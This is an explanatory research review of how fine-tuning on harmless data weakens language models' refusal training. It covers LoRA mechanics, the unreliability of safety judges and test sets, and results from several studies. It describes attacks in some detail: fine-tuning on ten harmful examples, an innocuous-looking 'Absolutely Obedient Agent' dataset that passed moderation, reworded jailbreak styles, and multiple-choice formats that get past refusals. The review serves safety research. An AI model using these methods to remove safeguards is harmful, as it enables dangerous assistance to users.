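# How the amount and content of harmless fine-tuning data weaken a language model's safety training

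## Fine-tuning, safety training and how one can undo the other

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that release these models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task, field or style. For example, a tutoring firm might fine-tune a model on worked maths problems, and a hospital might use its discharge letters. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that models refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, even when the data consists of ordinary instructions and whoever fine-tunes the model means no harm. Nearly all experiments on this effect use open models, whose weights anyone can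 download, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. It is not yet known whether the numbers would be similar for the much larger commercial models.

### Where refusal comes from

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections between its units. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples until it has a broad base of information. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or produce five more questions in the same style.

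Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, some of them refusals. Preference training follows, in which developers supply two answers to the same request and train the model to prefer the better one, either through a reward signal (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or directly on the pairs (direct preference optimisation, DPO). *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) credits such pairs with teaching a model which categories of request it should refuse.

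Training a language model to refuse requests comes late and is a small part of its overall training. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI illustrate the proportions, because the institute published every dataset. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then added 100 billion tokens of selected material and, for the 7-billion-parameter model, 50 billion tokens for handling long documents. Instruction tuning of the chat version used 2.15 million prompts, of which about 110,000, or 5%, came from safety datasets. Preference tuning used 260,000 prompts, about 27,000 of them from the same safety datasets. A last round of reinforcement learning used general chat, maths and code.

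Fine-tuning can make a model much less likely to help with harmful requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent the harmful requests of SORRY-Bench, a public test set, to copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saved at each stage of training. Another model judged whether each answer gave real help. The base model helped with 39.0% of the requests, though it did not necessarily refuse the other 61%, since an off-topic answer also gives no help. Olmo's developers first tuned the model to reason step by step, and that copy helped with 8.9%. They then instruction-tuned that copy to make the chat version, which helped with 3.0%.

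The later training stages reversed a little of this improvement. Latif and colleagues found that preference tuning raised the rate and that the finished chat model had a rate of 3.9%. Ettinger and colleagues computed a safety score for the same model, where higher is better. It went from 89.5 after instruction tuning to 89.9 after preference tuning and 87.6 at the end. The differences are small and the two teams disagree about which stage reduced safety, but both found the finished model slightly less safe than the instruction-tuned copy. A model can therefore lose some safety before any customer fine-tunes it.

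### The loss, the step and the epoch

A fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with the answer that the customer wants. Training searches for weights that make the wanted answers more probable, and it does this by lowering a single number, the loss. Leaving aside the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the loss that Qi and colleagues write down is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{prompt}_i;\ \theta)$$

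where θ stands for all the weights, m is the number of examples, and p is the probability that a model with those weights gives to the answer when it has the prompt in front of it. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns it into a sum over tokens. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds 0.11, and at 1 it adds nothing. The sum runs over the customer's examples and over nothing else.

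Training software lowers the loss in small moves. It takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient for that batch, and shifts the weights a little:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

Training on the batch moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient g to reduce the loss, which is why there is a minus sign. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move. One such move is an update step. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines an epoch as one full pass over the training set.

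The amount of fine-tuning can be measured in several ways, such as the number of different examples or the number of training steps, so two experiments with the same number of examples may have fine-tuned their models by very different amounts. With 1,000 examples, a batch size of 20 and 3 epochs, each epoch takes 1,000 / 20 = 50 steps, and the whole run takes 150. A run over 3,000 different examples, each seen once, also takes 150 steps at that batch size. Cutting the batch size to 5 in the first run raises its total to 600 steps on the same data.

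Training steps also differ in size. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on ordinary data, they followed its official recipe, with a learning rate of 0.00002. *Index SLM Technical Report* used one twentieth of that rate, 0.000001, for preference training. The learning rate alone does not determine how far the weights move, because common optimisers also rescale each step.

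### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. For a large model this is expensive, above all if each customer needs a separate copy. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the cheaper method that most people now use, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices beside them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), lightly simplified, a layer that used to compute Wx now computes

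$$y = W x + B A x$$

The frozen matrix W has k rows and d columns. A has r rows and d columns, B has k rows and r columns, and the rank r is much smaller than k or d. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reports reducing the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

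B usually starts at zero, so before the first training step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. After training, the developer can add BA to W and serve the sum. Although the original weights stay frozen, the model that answers users runs on W + BA, and its refusals depend on that sum. LoRA limits the rank of the update, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing harmful requests.

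### Why nothing holds the refusals in place

*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes how commercial fine-tuning services work. The provider aligns a model with instruction tuning and preference training, then offers it through an interface. The customer uploads a file of examples, and the service runs a light second round of training on them, typically with LoRA. This round does not repeat the costly preference training, so the provider assumes, usually without stating it, that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

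In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) describe the problem with that assumption in terms of two losses. The customer's loss measures how badly the model does on the customer's examples, and the safety loss measures how badly it does on safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. The provider wants the customer's loss to fall while the safety loss stays the same, but plain fine-tuning minimises only the customer's loss.

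Both losses depend on the same weights, however, and a little calculus gives the side effect of a single small step:

$$\text{change in safety loss} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

The dot product on the right is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step on the customer's data also helps safety. When they point in opposing directions, it is negative and the safety loss rises. When they are at right angles, the safety loss doesn't change to first order. The formula shows that training on a maths problem can affect refusals, but it doesn't predict whether the effect will be harmful or helpful. It also holds only for small steps, whereas a fine-tuning run combines hundreds of them.

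### What counts as alignment erosion

Alignment erosion here means a lasting decline in a model's trained safety behaviour, especially its refusal of harmful requests, caused by later fine-tuning. The literature has several names for it, most commonly "safety degradation". *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) uses "refusal erosion" more narrowly, for the refusal rate after instruction tuning minus the refusal rate after preference training. Because erosion is a change within one model, a low refusal rate after fine-tuning is not evidence of it without a measurement from before fine-tuning.

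Deliberately fine-tuning on harmful examples also removes refusals, and it takes far less training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and the share of test requests whose answers got the judge's worst possible rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The same attack on Llama 2, with a batch size of ten and five epochs, took five update steps and raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%. Making a harmful answer more probable leaves less probability for a refusal of the same request, so minimizing the loss directly reduces refusals. In another experiment, the team wrote ten conversations in which the model plays an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carries out innocent tasks. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, but after ten epochs of training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share was 87.3%. The cases that matter for alignment erosion are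 those in which nobody designed the data to do damage.

A jailbreak prompt words a request so that the model answers it, without changing the model's weights. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most effective style. The rewording exposed a weakness the model already had. Alignment erosion shows up when a model refuses a plain request before fine-tuning but no longer refuses the same request afterwards. The two can also combine. The system prompt about the obedient agent was not enough to break the original models' safety, and often triggered a refusal, but it worked after the fine-tuning.

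Catastrophic forgetting is harder to separate from the loss of safety training. It is the general tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while learning a new one, because the weights that adapt to the new task also served the old one. Safety training can cause forgetting too. *Index SLM Technical Report* found that training the model on refusals written by people, to which the model assigned low probability, made it refuse too much and caused catastrophic forgetting, whereas training it on refusals it had generated did not. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as one possible cause of lost refusals, alongside an inherent tension between being helpful and being harmless. Alssum and colleagues treat the whole problem as forgetting, with safety as the old task and the customer's data as the new one.

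Forgetting may well be part of the explanation, but it does not explain why refusals decline before general ability. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report that refusals can collapse after 100 harmless examples while general ability falls only mildly. If fine-tuning simply degraded the whole model, the two should decline together. The difference also matters in practice, because a customer will probably notice if a model gets worse at everything. A model that does the customer's task well but has stopped refusing harmful requests will pass the customer's tests unless they check for refusals.

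### The puzzle

A set of maths problems contains no instruction to stop refusing harmful requests. Yet refusals can fall after a model trains on it.

Three properties of harmless fine-tuning data could weaken a model's safety training. The first is volume, since more examples, passes or steps may do more damage whatever the examples contain. The second is distance, meaning how far the data lies from what the model already knows and would have written anyway, since unfamiliar answers may require larger changes to the weights. The third is content, since even harmless examples may have a format, tone or habit of compliance that spreads to harmful requests. These properties are hard to separate in practice. Customers who upload larger files often upload less familiar data too, so anyone who looked only at the number of examples would attribute the damage to volume.

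*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts existing explanations of how fine-tuning weakens safety training into those based on the data, such as its similarity to the safety examples, and those based on the model, such as the idea that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Three explanations are specific enough to test.

The first explanation is that only a minority of the examples weakens the safety training. These examples look harmless but would change the weights in much the same way that harmful examples do. If so, removing them should preserve the model's refusals, even if the customer replaces them with an equal number of other examples.

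Another explanation concerns the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a text. Fine-tuning may change the activations that a harmful request produces so that they no longer trigger a refusal. The model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The title of *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this possibility, in which a simple statistical test can still detect harmfulness in the activations even though the model refuses less reliably.

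The remaining explanation is that refusal may depend on a small or delicate part of the weights, which almost any sufficiently long training run will disturb. Guo and colleagues propose a version in which the fragile part is a narrow route from the model's internal signals to its output. If drift in the weights is the cause, a provider could monitor how far and in which directions they have moved without reading the customer's data, whereas if a subset of examples is to blame, someone has to find those examples.

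## How a loss of safety is measured, and when the measurement misleads

To test these explanations, researchers need to measure how much safety a model has lost. They usually send the model the same list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, score the answers, and compare the scores. The result depends heavily on the list and the scoring method. The same fine-tuned model can come out less safe than the original on one list and safer on another.

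### Four ways to score an answer

Keyword matching, the method that takes the least computation, searches each answer for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts every answer without one as harmful compliance. It therefore counts a string of nonsense the same way as instructions for a bomb. Hossain and colleagues compute the attack success rate in their toolkit this way. The rate also depends on how many tokens the model may write. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that changing this limit alone could shift keyword-based rates by up to 30%.

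A judge model, such as GPT-4, produces the harmfulness score. It receives the request, the answer and a set of usage rules, and rates the answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full help with a harmful request). Hossain and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini rate 150 answers from each of two test sets, then average the ratings. An average of 2 could mean that every answer was slightly harmful, or that a quarter were fully harmful and the rest were refusals. Qi and colleagues also reported the share of answers rated 5, which distinguishes the two cases.

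Other judges mark each answer as compliant or not. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) count an answer as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with a refusal or includes a warning. Everything else counts as a refusal, including nonsense and an answer that agrees to help but offers nothing useful. Their judge is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on 2,640 answers they labelled by hand.

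Safety classifiers, or guards, sort text by hazard. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, labels an exchange safe or unsafe and assigns a risk category, such as defamation or a type of crime. Below, the flagged rate is the share of answers that a classifier labels unsafe. It is often lower than the compliance rate, because a model can respond to a dubious request with harmless general information.

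These methods can disagree about a single answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) includes an exchange in which a user claims to have killed a friend and asks for a guide to destroying the evidence. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B replied "I can't fulfill that request" and then gave general tips on cleaning clothes. Keyword matching would count this as a refusal, but Llama Guard 3 labelled it unsafe. Xie and colleagues' rule would count it as compliance if the tips directly help, regardless of the opening words. A judge scoring from 1 to 5 could reasonably give it a middle score.

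Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) give an example of the opposite error in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. A user asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at dinner. A small Llama model, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, replied with a vague remark about the economy being "a disaster". The SORRY-Bench judge marked this as compliance, but Perspective API, Google's tool for rating toxicity from 0 to 1, gave it 0.04. A Mistral model with the same fine-tuning wrote a list of crude insults, which the judge also marked as compliance and Perspective API rated 0.90.

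### The test sets

Most studies of alignment erosion draw their harmful requests from a handful of public collections.

| Test set | Harmful requests | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Short commands, such as a request for bank-robbery instructions |
| HarmBench | 510 | 400 text requests and 110 with images, some about copyright |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | Ten requests in each of 44 categories |
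| HEx-PHI | 330 | Thirty requests in each of 11 categories, based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies |
| BeaverTails, evaluation set | 700 | Requests in 14 risk categories |
| XSTest | 200 | Unsafe requests, paired with 250 safe ones that look unsafe |

Qi and colleagues built HEx-PHI for their fine-tuning experiments. *BeaverTails* (2023) is a much larger collection, and its 700 evaluation requests are a small part of it.

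Rates from different sets can't be usefully compared. When Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on SORRY-Bench, 27 of them complied with between 20% and 50% of the requests. SORRY-Bench includes topics that many developers permit, such as legal advice, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model's safety training failed. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove requests from their set that people might make for good reasons. Studies also fine-tune on different data. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 recent methods for preserving safety and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used.

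Most of these sets measure a model's willingness to help more than the danger of its help. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success even if the code in the answer doesn't work, in order to separate willingness from ability. One of its developers searched Google for ten minutes on each of 20 AdvBench requests and found the answer to half of them.

### How far to trust the judges

Xie and colleagues compared automatic scores with human labels on 4,400 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 100 on their scale. Kappa was 37.3 for keyword matching, 39.0 for Llama Guard 2 (an older version of Meta's classifier), 78.9 for GPT-4o and 81.0 for the fine-tuned Mistral judge. The Mistral judge's score is probably inflated, because its training data contained other answers to the same requests. The comparison also slightly disadvantages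 Llama Guard 2, which looks for hazardous content, while the human labels recorded whether an answer complied with the request.

That difference in purpose explains some of the disagreement between judges. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven judges on the same answers and found an overall kappa of about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges that score compliance differed systematically from the classifiers that look for hazards. Even judges with identical instructions can give different rates. *MUSE* (2026) gave the same 190 conversation turns and the same prompt to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of the turns as compliance, and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. A team that changed judges between its "before" and "after" measurements could therefore measure a large gain or loss in safety even if the model had not changed.

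*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,442 human-checked answers and found them only slightly better than a coin flip on average. The judges marked some harmless answers as harmful, which inflated the reported success of attacks. Those answers came from adversarial attacks, and answers to plain requests are probably easier to judge. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, which used plain requests, two judges from different families agreed on 98.7% of answers from LoRA-tuned models. For fully fine-tuned models, whose answers were less fluent, they agreed on 93.3%. No person checked those labels, so both judges could have made the same mistakes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance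 but better at spotting explicit harm such as violence.

If a judge makes the same errors before and after fine-tuning, they largely cancel in the comparison. But fine-tuning changes how a model writes, which can change the judge's errors. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) measured this problem by fine-tuning Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% after.

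Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers without knowing which model had written them. All three confirmed a rise, but a smaller one than the classifier had measured. On one training run, the classifier measured a rise of 14.1 percentage points, while estimates based on the three readers' marks were 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6. One member of the team had read answers earlier and detected no rise. The share of Korean answers to harmless requests that the classifier flagged was also 5.5 points higher for the fine-tuned model. Some of that increase may be real, since nobody read those answers, but it suggests that the classifier reacted partly to the model's new style.

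Nikkumbh and colleagues detected no change in the English flagged rate, so a test only in English would have missed the effect. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly found that, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models fine-tuned on data in nine languages, the change in compliance depended on the language of both the training data and the test. Compliance rose fourfold in some settings.

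### The National Research Council study

The June 2026 study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council is the most thorough look at how these choices affect conclusions about harmless fine-tuning. They objected that earlier researchers had often chosen training settings arbitrarily. A customer normally picks the settings that give the best results on the task, so the team measured task accuracy alongside safety.

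They fine-tuned two Llama chat models, with 1 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-1B) and 8 billion (Llama-3.1-8B), and two Qwen chat models, with 4 billion (Qwen-3-4B) and 8 billion (Qwen-3-8B). Each model trained separately on five datasets:

- Alpaca, 12,750 general instructions with answers
- GSM8K, 7,473 school maths problems with worked solutions
- Science10k, 8,500 science questions with reasoning
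- ARC, 2,201 multiple-choice school science questions
- BoolQ, 9,064 true-or-false questions about a passage

They tried four LoRA settings, combining a rank of 16 or 64 with adapters on either two of the attention matrices or all the linear layers, for a total of 80 training runs. Each run lasted five epochs, and they tested the model after every epoch.

The safety test had 1,840 questions: all 440 from SORRY-Bench, the 200 unsafe ones from XSTest, the 700 from the BeaverTails evaluation set, and 500 more from BeaverTails that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful in intent. The team checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 78. The main safety measure came from Llama Guard 3, and a second one, for comparison, came from the SORRY-Bench judge.

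On average, the flagged rate rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell. Task accuracy kept improving for nearly all models and tasks, so the last checkpoint was usually the most accurate, and a customer would most likely choose it. At that point, only Llama-1B was less safe on average than when it started. The two 8B models were close to their starting rates, and Qwen-4B, which started with a high rate, had become safer. The team does not know why safety recovered.

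The table gives flagged rates (%) for the unmodified models and for the most accurate checkpoint on each task with checkable answers.

| Model | Unmodified | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Apart from the ARC results for the Qwen models, most of the changes are small or favourable. On GSM8K, Qwen-8B's rate of flagged answers rose from 6.8% to 7.0%, or about four more answers out of 1,840. Qwen-4B's rate on the same task fell by more than two thirds, while its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 72.8%.

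These results look milder than the same group's earlier ones. Fraser and colleagues found that compliance rose substantially in both of their open models after one epoch on Alpaca or Dolly, another set of general instructions, and then stayed high or kept rising through the fifth epoch. The two studies used different data, but they also used different judges. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1B on Alpaca, the flagged rate fell between the first and fifth epochs while the compliance rate rose overall. The fall in flagged answers therefore doesn't show that the model had started refusing again. It may have kept answering harmful requests in ways that Llama Guard classified as safe, or in ways too muddled for either judge to assess reliably.

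The choice of test set can also reverse the result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B had a flagged rate well below the original model's on the SORRY-Bench questions but above it on the 500 BeaverTails questions with clearly harmful intent. Someone who ran only SORRY-Bench would conclude that maths training had made the model safer. Pooling the questions doesn't resolve this, because the pooled rate depends on how many come from each set, and 1,200 of the 1,840 come from BeaverTails.

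### When a one-letter answer counts as harmful

Fine-tuning on ARC appeared to cause the worst losses of safety in the study, but Llama Guard had labelled many one-letter answers unsafe. Qwen-4B's flagged rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and Qwen-8B's from 6.8% to 35.8%. When the team read the answers, they found that the models often replied to open questions, including harmful requests, with a single letter, because every ARC training example has a single letter as its answer. BoolQ caused the same problem. A fine-tuned Llama-8B answered the request about destroying evidence with only "FALSE", which Llama Guard also labelled unsafe.

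A single-letter answer does not help anyone destroy evidence, so much of the apparent loss of safety was a loss of the ability to write an ordinary answer. The team suspects that Llama Guard fails on such exchanges because they are unlike anything in its training data.

The team detected the problem with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For an answer of n tokens,

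$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the measuring model, here the older GPT-2, gives to each token after the ones before it. Fluent English scores low and garbled text scores high. Across the Qwen-4B checkpoints, the flagged rate tended to rise with perplexity.

Switching to a compliance judge would not solve the problem. Xie and colleagues count an answer with no useful content as a refusal, so the same Qwen-4B model could look extremely safe even though it has not declined anything. If a user put a harmful question in multiple-choice form, the model might well pick the harmful option, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite evidence that this format can get past refusals. They suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the fine-tuning task. Both Qwen models' rates varied widely on ARC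 and BoolQ, so Qwen-4B's low rate of 5.2% after BoolQ may be as poor a guide to its safety as the 48.7% after ARC.

### SafeLoRA and its cost

Unreliable measurements also make it hard to know whether a remedy works. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that Hsu and colleagues published in 2024 to preserve safety during LoRA fine-tuning. It needs no extra data or training. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the chat model:

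$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

SafeLoRA treats V, which represents what post-training changed, as the direction of safety. After fine-tuning, SafeLoRA projects the LoRA update onto V. If the projected update differs too much from the original, it replaces the original. V also includes everything else the model learned in post-training, such as how to follow instructions, so "safety" is an imprecise label for it.

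The team compared ordinary LoRA with two SafeLoRA checkpoints, one chosen for accuracy and one for the lowest flagged rate. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the flagged rate, both in percent.

| Model and task | Unmodified | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-1B, Science10k | 26.1 / 9.4 | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 46.3 / 6.0 |
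| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

For Llama-8B on maths, the more accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint more than halved the flagged rate and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The safest checkpoint lost most of the gain from fine-tuning. Llama-1B lost at least eight points on science with either checkpoint. Qwen-4B improved in both accuracy and safety on maths, but Qwen-8B got worse in both on science.

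The comparison between plain LoRA and the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint is biased towards SafeLoRA, because the team chose the LoRA checkpoint for its accuracy and the SafeLoRA one for its score on the safety questions themselves. Luck probably accounts for some of the SafeLoRA checkpoint's low flagged rate. It is fairer to compare the two checkpoints chosen for accuracy. For Qwen-4B trained on ARC, SafeLoRA cut the flagged rate from 48.7% to as little as 4.5%, but the team also found that it made the answers more coherent, so much of the fall may simply reflect a return to whole sentences.

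### What a credible measurement needs

Measuring a loss of safety requires, at a minimum, testing the unmodified model on the same questions, with the same generation settings and the same judge. A flagged rate of 8% would be an improvement for Qwen-4B, which starts above that rate, and a deterioration for Llama-8B, which starts below it. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend also testing both versions of a model on harmless requests. If the judge flags more of those answers after fine-tuning, part of the rise on harmful requests may be due to the judge's errors.

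The measurement also needs to check whether answers are coherent. Perplexity is one option, but a fluent answer can still be irrelevant. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* instead gave its judges four labels: refusal, deflection (a lecture or safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. Counting incoherent answers separately keeps a broken model from being scored as either safe or dangerous.

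A compliance judge and a hazard classifier measure different things, so a rise on both is much stronger evidence of a loss of safety than a rise on either alone. If they disagree, someone should read the answers. Nikkumbh and colleagues advise having a native speaker read a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, and repeating the test in every language the model will be used in.

Finally, researchers should repeat the training with several random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the order of the examples. With the same model, data and settings, Fraser and colleagues measured a compliance rate of 73% or 82% depending on the seed. A single model's answers can also vary when they are randomly sampled. One of their models responded to a request for abuse of Asian students with a reprimand, then produced the abuse when the request was repeated. The error bands that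 Vishnubhotla and colleagues plot show variation between LoRA settings, not between seeds, so differences of one or two points in their results could be due to chance.

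## How much data it takes: examples, passes and update steps

The simplest explanation of alignment erosion is that more fine-tuning does more damage. Testing it means first deciding which quantity counts as "more".

### What "volume" can mean

A customer knows the number of distinct examples, but that number doesn't account for their length. The loss is a sum over answer tokens, so a long answer provides more training signal than a short one. Each of the 2,201 ARC answers in the National Research Council study was a single letter, so one pass trained the model on little more than 2,201 answer tokens. If the answers in a general instruction set average 60 tokens, the same number of examples contains about 132,000 answer tokens.

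With n examples, E epochs and a batch size of B, a run takes T = nE/B update steps. Multiplying by the learning rate gives a rough measure of how far the weights could travel:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \approx \eta\,\frac{nE}{B}$$

Adam-family optimisers, the usual choice, rescale the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly η or less per step. Λ is therefore an approximate ceiling on how far any one weight moves. The actual movement is usually much smaller because successive steps partly cancel out. Λ can't be compared between full fine-tuning and LoRA, because in LoRA the learning rate applies to the small added matrices.

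The last quantity is the share of the training mixture that one kind of example makes up. A hundred refusals are half of a 200-example file but only 0.2% of a 50,000-example one.

### The 2023 experiments on ordinary data

Qi and colleagues, whose experiments drew attention to the problem, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which are now several generations old. They fine-tuned both models for one epoch on Alpaca and, separately, on Dolly. They also attached an image encoder to Llama 2 and trained the model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. The models answered the 330 HEx-PHI requests before and after fine-tuning, with the same system prompt each time, and GPT-4 rated the answers. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating, 5, and the average harmfulness score.

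| Model and data | Rated 5, before | Rated 5, after | Average score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 1.29, 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 1.25, 2.11 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 1.05, 1.79 |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 1.05, 1.61 |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | 1.05, 1.95 |

All five runs made the model less safe. Safety consistently fell more for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, perhaps because the original safety training covered those topics less thoroughly.

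Alpaca has about 50,000 examples and Dolly about 15,000. At the official batch size of 128, one pass takes Llama 2 about 390 steps on Alpaca and 120 on Dolly. Alpaca used more than three times as much data and as many steps, but its rate was only four points higher, and the datasets also differ in content. How much training GPT-3.5 received is unknown, because OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of epochs.

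When the team fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cutting the batch size to 64, 32 or 16 generally produced more harmful answers. They suggested that the updates had become larger and less stable. But a smaller batch also means more updates. At a batch size of 16, one pass takes about 3,100 steps. Combined with the higher learning rate, that raises Λ from about 0.008 to 0.16, a twentyfold increase in dose from the same examples.

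Training for more epochs did not steadily increase the harm. The team's explanation was that an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers. That would fit the later National Research Council result, in which the rate of flagged answers fell after the first epoch or two.

Finally, they tested whether adding refusals to the training data would help. GPT-3.5's rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 added refusals, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The gap between the last two rates is eight answers out of 330, which could easily be chance. The first 250 refusals lowered the rate somewhat, but adding more had no visible further effect.

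The same refusals lowered the rate more when they were added to the deliberately harmful data. With 100 harmful examples, adding ten refusals cut the rate from 91.8% to 72.1%, adding 50 cut it to 26.4%, and adding 100 cut it to 23.0%. Those 100 refusals made up half the file and lowered the rate by 69 points, compared with 10 points for the 1,000 refusals that made up 2% of their file. The rate had also started much higher with the harmful data, and both series levelled off near 20%. Neither restored the model's original safety, which the team attributed to the method, since the original safety training had used reinforcement learning as well as examples.

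### A run that did little damage

A similar dataset had almost no effect in a later experiment. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) needed clean models for comparison in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, which develops a way to trace bad answers to the training examples responsible. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on 4,750 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, using LoRA with a rank of 4, a batch size of 8 and three epochs. That comes to about 1,780 steps, more than four times as many as Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2.

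After fine-tuning, a classifier judged 0.53% of Llama 2's replies to 1,000 harmful requests to be harmful, compared with 1.27% of Qwen's and 11.4% of Llama 3's. Li and colleagues concluded that clean data had little effect on safety. They did not report the rates before fine-tuning, so Llama 3's 11.4% could reflect its original behaviour or a substantial loss of safety. The missing figure hardly matters for Llama 2, whose rate on this test could have risen by at most 0.53 percentage points.

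Several differences could explain the contrast with the 2023 result, including the smaller number of examples, the cleaned data, the small adapter and the judge. Still, the experiment shows that more than a thousand steps on harmless instructions don't always break a model's refusals. Adding 250 harmful examples, 5% of the file, raised the rates to between 99.2% and 100%.

The effect of fine-tuning depends on the model as well as the training recipe. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) fine-tuned models on a random set of benign examples as a baseline for its attacks. It reported harmful compliance rates after this training of 20.2% and 21.9% for two Llama models, 12.1% for GPT-3.5, 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 0% for GPT-4o.

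### The elasticity argument

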